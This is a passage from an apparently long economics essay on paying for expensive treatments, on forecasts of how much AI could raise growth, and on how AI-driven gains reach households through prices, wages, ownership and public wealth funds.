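Under a subscription, the drug maker keeps its patent and the buyer pays the same amount however many patients are treated. In 2015 Australia agreed to pay makers of hepatitis C drugs about A$1 billion over five years for as much as it needed. Each extra patient then cost almost nothing in drugs, which gave health officials a reason to look for more of them. Suerie Moon and Elise Erickson estimated in 2019 that the price would be about A$9,600 per patient. Roughly half of Australians with the disease had started treatment by 2021. A subscription helps only if someone also finds and treats the patients, and results in the United States have varied. Louisiana and Washington State both tried subscriptions in 2019. Samantha Auty and colleagues found that prescriptions rose several-fold in Louisiana's health programme for people on low incomes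 but hardly changed in Washington's.

Outcome-based contracts address a different risk, that an expensive treatment might not last. If Casgevy failed in one patient in five and Vertex refunded the full $2.2 million each time, the average bill would fall to $1.76 million. More than 30 American states have joined a federal scheme that negotiates such contracts for sickle-cell therapies, but it is too early to judge the results. The contracts protect the buyer's budget, but they require tracking each patient for years and don't add hospital beds.

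Pooled purchasing has the longest record. A fund that combines orders from dozens of countries can negotiate a lower price, and manufacturers can plan larger batches. The fund needs a way to check quality. WHO began approving HIV generics for this purpose in 2001, and in 2004 the FDA started a faster review of generics that PEPFAR would buy, according to *Generic and low dose antiretroviral therapy in adults and children*. The Global Fund, in *Global Fund Report Shows Countries Fought to Protect Essential Health Services* (2026), says its partnership has helped save 72 million lives since 2002, though that figure covers all its work, not just purchasing. A large buyer can also push prices too low. Generic makers warned as early as 2012 that HIV drug prices were becoming too low to sustain production.

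Releasing research data openly helps at the start of the process, by letting more people begin work on a treatment. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna gave the first volunteer its vaccine about nine weeks later. Heidi Williams found in 2013 that genes whose sequences a company had temporarily controlled attracted 20% to 30% less later research and product development than genes whose sequences had always been public. But trials still need funding, and a company may be less willing to pay for one if rivals can use the results.

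### Which of these costs AI could lower

AI can reduce the cost of working with documents and data. It could help a generic maker prepare applications for dozens of regulators, which matters because only one of lenacapavir's six licensed makers had applied in South Africa by August 2026. It could also forecast demand, search medical records for undiagnosed patients and track outcomes for a contract. In rural clinics, it could advise nurses on cases that used to need a doctor.

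AI could do much less about the largest bills. A state still has to find $3.95 million for each dose of Fayuvi, and a sickle-cell patient still has to spend weeks in hospital. Better forecasts could not have changed the American decision not to help South Africa. AI also can't make a sex worker or a gay man feel safe in a clinic where staff might humiliate them or report them to the police, a barrier that UNAIDS emphasises.

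AI could be most useful in helping to design treatments that are easier to deliver. Two injections a year are easier to provide than a daily pill, and KJ's gene editor went into his bloodstream, so he didn't need a bone marrow transplant. If researchers could treat sickle-cell disease the same way, patients would avoid chemotherapy and most of the hospital stay. But companies would have to choose that goal, and the patients who would benefit most live where companies can earn the least.

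### Who is owed the benefits

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, from July 2026, argues that companies owe something to those patients too. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contend that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from technologies that are both transformative and beneficial. A theoretical chance to buy a drug would not be enough. Their argument has five grounds:

- Human rights. The Universal Declaration of 1948 includes a right to share in the benefits of science, and some people need technology to meet basic needs such as health.
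- Beneficence. People who can do enormous good at a small cost to themselves ought to do it.
- Luck. A child in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one in a rich country, and neither chose where to be born.
- Shared knowledge. Inventors build on centuries of other people's work and on publicly funded schools, laboratories and power grids.
- Global institutions. The rules of trade and finance help to keep some people poor, so those who gain from the rules owe something to those who lose.

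None of these arguments is enough alone. For example, the human-rights argument stops applying once people's basic needs are met, and critics of the beneficence argument deny that morality can demand large sacrifices. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore rely on the arguments together. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so his conclusion would place duties on his own employer.

The main objection is that sharing the benefits would weaken the incentive to invent. Companies that expect to give their drugs away would develop fewer of them, and future patients would have fewer treatments. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that inventors may deserve a larger share, as long as they don't keep all the benefits, and that institutions should reward invention while spreading its results. They leave the choice of mechanism to further research, which is reasonable for philosophers but means the objection is only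 partly answered.

How much lower prices would reduce drug development depends on which patients pay less. Pierre Dubois and colleagues estimated in 2015 that when a drug market grows by 10%, companies develop about 2.5% more new drugs for it. If the poorest countries supplied 2% of a drug's revenue, giving up that revenue would reduce new drugs by only about 0.5%. Gilead could license lenacapavir freely in 120 countries because few people there would ever have paid $28,000. For diseases found mostly in poor countries, patents offer little reward, so donors already have to provide much of the incentive.

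The objection is much stronger for Fayuvi. Nearly all its revenue will come from a few thousand children in rich countries, and cutting the price to $1 million would reduce that revenue by three-quarters. By the same estimate, a loss that size across a whole market would mean almost 30% fewer new drugs, although Dubois and colleagues did not study changes that large. A government that wanted both a lower price and new gene therapies would have to pay for some of the research itself.

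## How quickly AI raises economic output

Governments and families could afford more treatments like Fayuvi if the economy grew faster. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). At that rate, income doubles every 35 years. It would double in 18 years at 4% growth, and in less than three years at the 30% that some people who follow AI expect.

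AI can raise output by making existing tasks cheaper, for example by halving the hours a bank needs to process a loan. It can also lead to new products, which add to GDP once people pay for them, and it can speed up research, which leads to further savings and better products. Savings on existing tasks are the easiest to measure, so most estimates start with them.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of output that AI would affect within ten years by the average saving on the cost of producing it:

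4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

By this estimate, AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) by about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The same percentage increase in a $60,000 income would add about $400 a year by the end of the ten years.

Acemoglu got the 4.6% by multiplying two earlier estimates: AI could help with tasks that make up about 20% of output, and, according to research on computer vision, replacing people would be worth the cost for only 23% of the tasks that AI could do. For the savings, he averaged the results of experiments in which workers used early chatbots to write documents or answer customers. The average saving was 27% of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so this is a saving of 14.4% of total costs.

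All of these inputs now look too low because AI has improved. The 23% is the most out of date. Companies that wanted a vision system in those years usually had to pay for one built for their own task, but a general-purpose model can now do thousands of tasks for a small fee. If AI were worth using for every task in the original 20%, the gain would be 2.9% instead of 0.66%. AI can also now complete some tasks, such as writing a program, that it could once only help with. If that also doubled the savings, the gain would be about 5.8%.

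Newer estimates are mostly higher, but they vary widely. In a reply to Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over a decade (cited in Jones and Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, 2026). Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also starts from Acemoglu's method but covers more occupations. It estimates that AI could substantially affect about 40% of output, but that GDP would be 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075, partly because businesses would adopt AI gradually.

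All three estimates leave out most of what AI might do for research. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that research is the most important way AI could raise growth, and that even a moderate shift towards research done by computers could double productivity growth. This is a fair criticism of any estimate that claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy. The omission matters less over ten years than over thirty, since research takes years to turn into products. Research has also become harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that the United States had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income growing at the same rate, so AI would have to do a lot of extra research before growth sped up.

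### Weak links

Multiplying the share of output that AI affects by the saving it brings gives a good estimate of the gain from small changes. This method can't estimate the gain if AI makes a large part of the economy's work almost free, because the gain then depends on how much the remaining work limits total output.

The economist Michael Kremer compared production to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring had gone brittle in the cold. In production, too, one task can limit the output however well the others are done. Economists call such tasks weak links. Even if architectural drawings and hospital paperwork were free, builders would still need bricklayers and hospitals would still need nurses.

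How much the weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, firms use only about 5% more of it relative to the other. If σ is zero, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, as cars and wheels are. If σ is one or more, doing an unlimited amount of a single task would be enough to produce unlimited output, which is hard to believe of tasks like making drawings or doing paperwork.

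Jones and Tonetti work out what happens when some tasks become completely free and nothing else changes. If those tasks made up a share *s* of costs, total output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so making 30% of tasks free multiplies output by 1/0.7, a gain of only 43%. The earlier formula for speeding up one stage of a process has the same form when that stage takes no time.

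| Tasks that become free | Share of costs | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| The example above | 30% | 1.17 | 1.43 | 2.9 |
| Half of all paid work, roughly what people could do remotely at a computer | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, and they cite a 2025 study by Alwyn Young that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (machines, buildings and software) at 0.4 to 0.5. At 0.3, free and unlimited office work would raise output by about 19%. That would be far more than most economic policies achieve, but the United States gains as much from nine years of ordinary growth.

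The formula probably understates the long-run gain, because it assumes that nothing else changes, including that nobody moves from the free tasks to the remaining ones. If all the workers and equipment moved and were just as useful in their new jobs, output in the 30% example would roughly double (1/0.7² is 2.04). Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the 43% gain is a better guide to the first few years, and the doubling is an upper limit for later.

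The weak-link argument has some historical support. Conversable Economist quotes Charles Jones's point that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity has risen by far less. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet also didn't lift American growth above 2% for long, though they may have kept it from falling below that rate.

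Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. They also estimate that machines get better at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people do, so the main gain comes from moving tasks from people to machines.

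These figures are less reliable than they look because Jones and Tonetti measured how many tasks businesses had automated in each decade by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks and judge each one. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, machines may have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people across American business. The general argument doesn't depend on that number, but their forecasts do.

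They make two main forecasts. Both allow AI to automate research as well as production. In the slower one, automation continues at the pace it has had across American business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth had stayed at 2%. In the faster one, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, then accelerates without limit before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

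### The case for very fast growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) conclude that AI could plausibly make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now if it can replace human labour broadly. They don't think anyone should be confident of this, however.

They argue that a shortage of workers normally limits growth, because companies can build machines quickly but can't add workers as fast. If a firm doubles its machines and keeps the same staff, output less than doubles, and each further machine adds less. AI would remove this limit if it could do everything workers do, because firms could then use their profits to build AI workers as well as machines. Suppose a robot with AI produces enough in a year, after its running costs, to pay for one more robot. One robot becomes two after a year, four after two years and about a thousand after ten.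 A human workforce growing at 1% a year would be only about 10% larger after the same decade.

Research would add to this growth, because some of the new AI workers would be scientists and engineers. They would design better robots, which would produce more output to spend on research. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so doubling the workers and machines while also adding new ideas would more than double output. Each round of growth would be faster than the last.

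Even partial automation could bring years of faster growth. Erdil and Besiroglu distinguish a permanently higher growth rate from a one-time rise in output, which can still take years. If AI made 90% of tasks free over 20 years and σ, which measures how easily some tasks can substitute for others, were 0.5, output would grow tenfold, or about 12% a year. With σ at 0.3, output would grow to 2.7 times its starting level, or about 5% a year. After the 20 years, growth would slow to the pace at which people improved at the remaining 10% of tasks.

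Jones and Tonetti don't dispute the mechanism. In their own model, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task. The disagreement is about how soon machines could do nearly all of the essential tasks, including physical work. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that large gains have to wait until AI has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

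In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's analysis but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones does. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. Some economists now have models in which both groups could be right. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a review of this research, describes one in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough.

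The weakest part of Jones and Tonetti's case is the assumption, in both forecasts, that AI will automate work no faster than some industry has before. The computer industry's past pace of automation comes from machines that people had to program for each task. If general-purpose AI learned most office work within a few years, even their faster forecast could be too slow for that part of the economy.

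Physical work is a much bigger problem for the optimists. Robots need factories, motors, metals and electricity, and people have to install and repair them until other robots can. At 30% annual growth, output doubles every two years and eight months. If the mix of output stayed the same, the number of houses, power stations and mines opened each year would have to double just as often. Land and minerals would remain limited even if robots did all the work. Governments could also reserve some jobs for people. *GATE* (2025) models AI automation with several bottlenecks but leaves out such rules, though it mentions lawyers and judges as likely cases.

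Annual growth several percentage points above the usual rate therefore seems possible without capable robots until AI has automated most office tasks, but growth of 30% a year does not. How fast robots learn to do household repairs or nursing is a better guide to which rate to expect than further progress in programming or mathematics, which would still leave physical work limiting growth.

### How long earlier technologies took

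These calculations all assume that people use AI's capabilities. Earlier technologies often took longer than a person's career to go from a working invention to a visible effect on output.

Factory electrification is the standard example. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by the economic historian Paul David. A typical factory ran on one large steam engine, which turned long overhead shafts connected to each machine by belts. At first, owners who switched to electricity usually replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but left the work organised as before.

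The large gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required, use lighter single-storey buildings and shut down one machine without stopping the others. This required new factories, which few owners wanted to build while the old ones still made money. Electricity from central power stations also had to become cheaper, which happened in the United States after about 1914. Electric motors supplied about half of factory power by 1920, and David linked their spread to roughly half of the rapid improvement in manufacturing productivity during the 1920s. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate's banking committee that the change was not complete until the 1940s.

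Poorer countries often waited longer still for new technologies. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over nearly two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag ranged from more than a century for steam and motor ships to less than 20 years for personal computers. Newer technologies arrived faster, and differences in how long countries took to adopt technologies explained at least a quarter of the gap in their incomes. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that technologies now reach poor countries sooner, but the gap in how heavily people use them has grown. AI already seems to fit that pattern, since people in rich countries use Claude much more heavily.

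A new technology can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a week, then assigns five of them to reorganise its work around AI. Output falls to 95 for the same hours, so measured productivity drops by 5%. The five are developing a better way of working, but statisticians don't count that as output. When the new system starts and the five return to their old jobs, output might rise to 110. Productivity then seems to jump by 16% in a year, though part of that is the return on work done earlier.

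Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve because it dips before it climbs. They estimated that if statisticians had counted such unseen investment in computers and software, US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher than the official figure. The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI after a few disappointing years, but people selling AI can also use it to present poor results as a sign of later success. One way to check is to see whether productivity is rising at the firms that reorganised first while the rest are still in the dip.

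### Whether AI is spreading faster

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will follow much the same course as electricity, because organisations, laws and habits still have to change. The strongest evidence against them is how quickly people have taken up chatbots. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that almost 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The internet took about two years from its commercial launch to reach 20%, and personal computers took three.

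Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the survey counted anyone who used AI at all. The survey estimated that people used AI in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI cut the time needed for that work by a quarter, productivity would rise by about 0.1% to 0.9%. The comparison with computers is also uneven, because a family in 1984 had to spend thousands of dollars on a computer, while anyone with a phone can use a chatbot for free.

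When the same researchers later asked workers how much time AI saved them, users reported saving 5.4% of their hours, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the saving was 1.4%, or about 34 minutes a week. Output rises only if people spend that time on more work. If they spend it on leisure, they are better off, but GDP stays the same.

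An office that gives its staff chatbots and changes nothing else is like a factory that attached an electric motor to its old shafts. The greater gains would come from reorganising the work, for instance by letting AI handle routine insurance claims from start to finish and sending only the disputed ones to people. In principle, this should take less time than electrification did, because a company can change its software without a new building, new firms can design their work around AI from the start, and AI can help write the new procedures. But AI can't easily resolve who is liable when a claim goes wrong, or overcome a manager's resistance to giving up half a department.

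Forty years therefore seems too long for software firms and other office businesses, where mistakes do little harm and competitors can move quickly. Forty years is more believable for hospitals, construction and government, which employ far more people than the software industry does. These slower parts of the economy will affect the national figures most, for the reason Jones and Tonetti give.

### The American figures for 2026

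The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2023. Output rose by about 1.1% over the three months, and the annual rate is what growth would be if that pace lasted for a year. Quarterly rates also vary widely. The rate was 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025.

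AI certainly contributed to US economic growth, but mostly because companies were building the equipment to run it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, and software investment at 9.6%. These numbers come from the government's first estimate, which put overall growth at 3.4%. Tax cuts and refunds also kept shoppers spending, according to the Kansas Press Association's *US economy heats up on AI investment, consumer spending* (2026). Home building shrank, partly because data centres competed for the same resources.

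A data centre counts towards GDP while companies are building it, whether or not anyone finds a good use for it. But spending on data centres adds to GDP growth only if it rises from year to year. If companies spend $300 billion one year and $400 billion the next, the increase adds $100 billion to output. Another $400 billion in the third year would add nothing to growth. Heather Long, the chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and doubts that the economy can keep up its recent pace, the Kansas Press Association reports.

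Much of the equipment also comes from abroad, and GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If a $10 billion data centre includes $6 billion of imported chips and servers, statisticians add $10 billion for investment and subtract $6 billion for imports, so American GDP rises by $4 billion. Imports of all kinds took about 2.6 percentage points off the third-quarter growth rate, according to *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026). Headlines about an investment boom therefore overstate how much of it was American output.

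Productivity is a better test of whether AI is making work more efficient. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years and close to the average since the 1940s. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure because it reports the growth in that single quarter as an annual rate. Productivity actually rose about 0.9% in those three months and about 1.2% over the previous nine.

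The bureau calculated the 2.1% before the government raised its estimate of GDP. If the extra output came mainly from businesses and the count of hours doesn't change, the figure should rise to about 2.4%.

Even then, it would be hard to tell how much of the growth came from AI. Productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, according to Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), so the rise began before most businesses used chatbots. Aghion and Bunel's 0.7 points a year would be a large effect, but productivity growth often changes by more than that from year to year for other reasons. Acemoglu's 0.07 points would be too small to detect. The growth figures do count against the faster of Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, in which income per person was already growing by 4.2% a year at the start of the 2020s.

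A clearer sign would be productivity growth of 3% or more for several years, including in industries that neither make nor sell AI. Computers and the internet raised productivity by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, and growth then fell by about half.

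## How economic gains reach households

Even several years of 3% productivity growth would help a household only if some of the extra output reached it. AI can increase what a household can buy by lowering prices or by raising its pay, its income from anything it owns, or the payments it gets from the government.

### Lower prices

Lower costs lead to lower prices mainly when companies compete. Suppose AI cuts the cost of preparing a simple will from $60 to $20. If many firms offer wills, any firm that keeps its old price loses customers, so the price falls by about $40. A monopolist would keep part of the saving, cutting the price by only $20 in the standard textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises.

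Lower prices can be the fastest of the three routes because companies can change prices overnight. They also help people who don't work, but they do little for people who buy little of what gets cheaper.

Most of the value of past inventions has gone to customers. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus used data on American business productivity and profits from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators kept about 2.2% of an innovation's value to society over its whole life. They captured about 7% of the gain at first, but that share shrank by about a fifth each year as rivals caught up.

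That figure is an average across the economy, and AI companies may keep more. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, describes two possible futures. In one, competition makes AI cheap and available everywhere. In the other, a few companies dominate because larger firms have more data and computing power and can use their AI to build better AI.

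Consumer chatbots fit the first future so far. Their worldwide revenue was at most about 8% of the value they created for American users and their makers together, close to Nordhaus's 7% for a young innovation. But investors seem to expect something closer to the second. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, values a half stake in the largest American AI companies at $7 trillion, which makes them worth about $14 trillion in total. To justify that price with a 5% return, they would eventually have to earn $700 billion a year. If they kept only 2.2% of the value they created, they would have to create about $32 trillion a year, roughly the output of the United States. Some of the profit would be an ordinary return on data centres, which Nordhaus leaves out, and some of these companies also have other businesses. Even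 so, either investors expect AI companies to keep much more than 2%, or the shares are overpriced.

Price cuts can still be worth a lot. If a household spends $50,000 a year and AI halves the price of things that make up 30% of that spending, the household can buy everything it bought before for $42,500. Its real income, meaning what its money can buy, rises by about 18% (50,000/42,500 ≈ 1.18).

The other 70% of the budget may not get cheaper. A home carer can wash and dress only so many people in a morning. If pay rises in other jobs, care agencies have to raise pay too or lose their staff, so care becomes more expensive even though the work hasn't changed. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. It is the weak-link problem applied to a household budget. Since 2000, official US price indexes for televisions have fallen by more than 95%, while those for hospital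 services have more than tripled.

Rent is a different problem because land in popular cities is limited, so tenants with more to spend can bid up rents. If the household in the example pays $17,500 in rent, a 43% increase would cancel its gain. Building more homes would protect that gain better than improvements in AI would.

### Dearer phones and electricity

So far, AI has also made some things more expensive. Data centres need many memory chips, which phones and computers also use. Supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the world's memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC (reported in Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026 and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14%.

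The average has risen partly because cheap models are disappearing, so the price of a particular phone may have risen less. But losing these models makes matters worse for poorer buyers. IDC expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. An American who replaces a $300 phone every three years would pay about $29 a year more after a 29% rise. The same increase could leave someone in Malawi without a smartphone, and therefore without access to a free chatbot. The shortage should ease when manufacturers open new memory factories, but these take years to build.

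The evidence on how data centres affect electricity bills is mixed. A power grid has large fixed costs, such as lines and substations, and a new data centre can help pay for them. In a 2025 study, Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, prices tended to rise less in American states where demand grew more. But new demand can raise prices where power plants are scarce. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions to make sure it will have enough plants. Its independent monitor calculated that data centres, including ones not yet built, accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the auction for 2025–26.

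That comes to about $140 per person in the region. Homes use a little over a third of the electricity, so the direct effect on household bills would be closer to $50 per person. Businesses may pass on some of the rest to their customers. Regulators can limit these costs by making data centres pay for the power plants and lines they need.

### When automation raises pay

Average pay equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, the part of income that goes to employees. If the average worker produces $200,000 a year and the labour share is 50%, average pay including benefits is $100,000. If AI then raises output per worker by 10%, to $220,000, and the labour share falls to 48%, average pay still rises, to $105,600. But if the labour share falls to 45%, average pay falls to $99,000 even though the economy has grown.

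AI's effect on a particular job depends partly on how much more customers buy when the price drops. Suppose AI halves the time a translator needs for each document, and the price halves too. If customers then order three times as many translations, agencies need 50% more translators. If they order only 20% more, agencies need 40% fewer. Pay will probably rise or fall with the number of jobs.

Workers can lose more from mediocre AI than from excellent AI. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo warn about "so-so" automation, which is just good enough to replace a worker but saves little. If a company replaces a $60,000 employee with a system that costs $55,000, it saves only $5,000 a year, which it can use to lower prices or spend on other things. If the system costs $5,000, the company saves $55,000, which can create demand for other people's work. This holds as long as there are still tasks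 that only people can do well. If AI could do everything more cheaply, nobody would have to pay a person more than the cost of the machine.

AI can also narrow the gaps in performance between workers. Barr describes an experiment in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses. AI cut the time they needed by 40% and improved quality by 18%, and the people who had done worst without it improved most. This could raise the pay of beginners, but it could lower the pay of experts whose skills are no longer rare. Workers with less education are also less likely to use AI. In a Federal Reserve survey, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used it in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high-school education or less.

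Pay can lag behind output for decades. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that British output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages caught up over the rest of the century, too late for two generations of workers. Today's workers have votes, unions and public schools, which most people in 1800 lacked, but their pay still depends on how badly employers need them. Higher pay also doesn't directly help people who are retired, too ill to work or looking after relatives.

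### The American labour share and jobs in 2026

American employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income in wages and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share is below half. One percentage point is about $320 billion a year, or roughly $2,000 for each American worker.

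A second official measure of the labor share covers only businesses outside farming and adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. It was at a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

AI can't explain most of the decline, because most of it happened before generative AI existed. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the business measure was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. So roughly nine to twelve of the thirteen points lost since 1960 were lost before ChatGPT came out. GDN Online lists weaker unions and the move of well-paid manufacturing jobs abroad among the causes. An economist quoted in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record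 low* (Roytburg, 2026) says the recent rise in productivity also began before AI.

Some economists doubt that the decline in the labour share reflects weak pay. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, points out that wages and salaries rose 68% between early 2015 and early 2026, while rental income rose 92%. National accounts count as income the rent that homeowners would otherwise pay, so expensive housing lowers the labour share even if pay is growing well. This is a good objection to the 49.6% figure but not to the business measure, which leaves out owner-occupied homes and is also at a record low. The New York Fed found the labour share falling across all industries, according to the Star-Telegram. Corporate profits reached 12.2% of income, the highest since at least 1929. AI may account for some of the latest drop, both by replacing workers and by raising the profits of companies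 that sell chips and computing, but nobody has separated those effects from the older causes.

The evidence on jobs is more reassuring. In November 2026 Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far and some signs that AI was adding jobs, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He had reached a similar view in July, based on a survey of company executives and a study of job adverts. He also warned of serious short-term disruption if companies deploy AI quickly.

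Young people looking for a first job are the main exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Interest rates were rising at the same time, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic, so AI may explain only part of the fall. Economists at Anthropic found in March 2026 that hiring of young workers had slowed in exposed jobs, though unemployment in those jobs had not clearly risen. Employers can stop hiring without dismissing anyone, so unemployment figures may miss the early effects of AI.

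### Ownership and public wealth funds

If more income goes to owners, a household's gain depends on how much it owns. Barr reports that the poorer half of American households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth, the richest tenth hold 59% and the richest thousandth hold 15%. If AI added $1 trillion to American wealth and it was divided the same way, households would gain an average of less than $450 each in the poorer half and more than $1.1 million each in the richest thousandth. Share prices respond to good news within seconds, so these gains can arrive quickly, but only for households that already own shares.

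A public wealth fund makes everyone a part-owner of its investments. The government puts money or shares into the fund and spends some of the return each year on public services or equal payments to residents. Alaska has the longest record of paying cash. Its voters created a fund for part of the state's oil revenue in 1976, and the fund has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years.

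Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated in 2016 that the payments kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty each year. These results are encouraging, but the dividend is small, so they can't show how people would respond to one large enough to live on.

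Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced in June 2026, would build a fund from AI companies' shares. Companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock. The fund could pay out 5% of its average value each year. With $7 trillion in the fund and 342 million Americans, the dividend would be

5% × $7 trillion / 342 million ≈ $1,023 a year

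That matches Sanders's promise of more than $1,000 each. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Sanders acknowledges that many AI firms don't make a profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Several of the largest technology companies pay out less than 0.5% of their market value a year. At 0.5%, each American would get about $102. To support the full amount, the companies would have to pay their shareholders a total of $700 billion a year.

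Existing shareholders, including people with pensions, would also lose half of their stake. A congressional report warns that the bill could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* raises concerns about the power of the commission that would vote the fund's shares. Sanders considers that power a main purpose of the bill because it would let the public block harmful decisions. A government could avoid the concern about power by holding non-voting shares.

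Even so, about seven in ten Americans supported such a transfer of stock in a June 2026 survey, according to Fortune (2026). President Trump has also talked about giving the public "pieces" of AI companies. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but any bill would still need Trump's signature.

### Taxes, capital accounts and the windfall clause

Governments could also tax AI profits or AI use. A tax on use raises money sooner because it doesn't depend on companies making a profit, but it also raises the price for a hospital or small business that uses AI well. In May 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model. If AI companies sold $200 billion of services a year, this would raise $6 billion a year, or about $18 per American.

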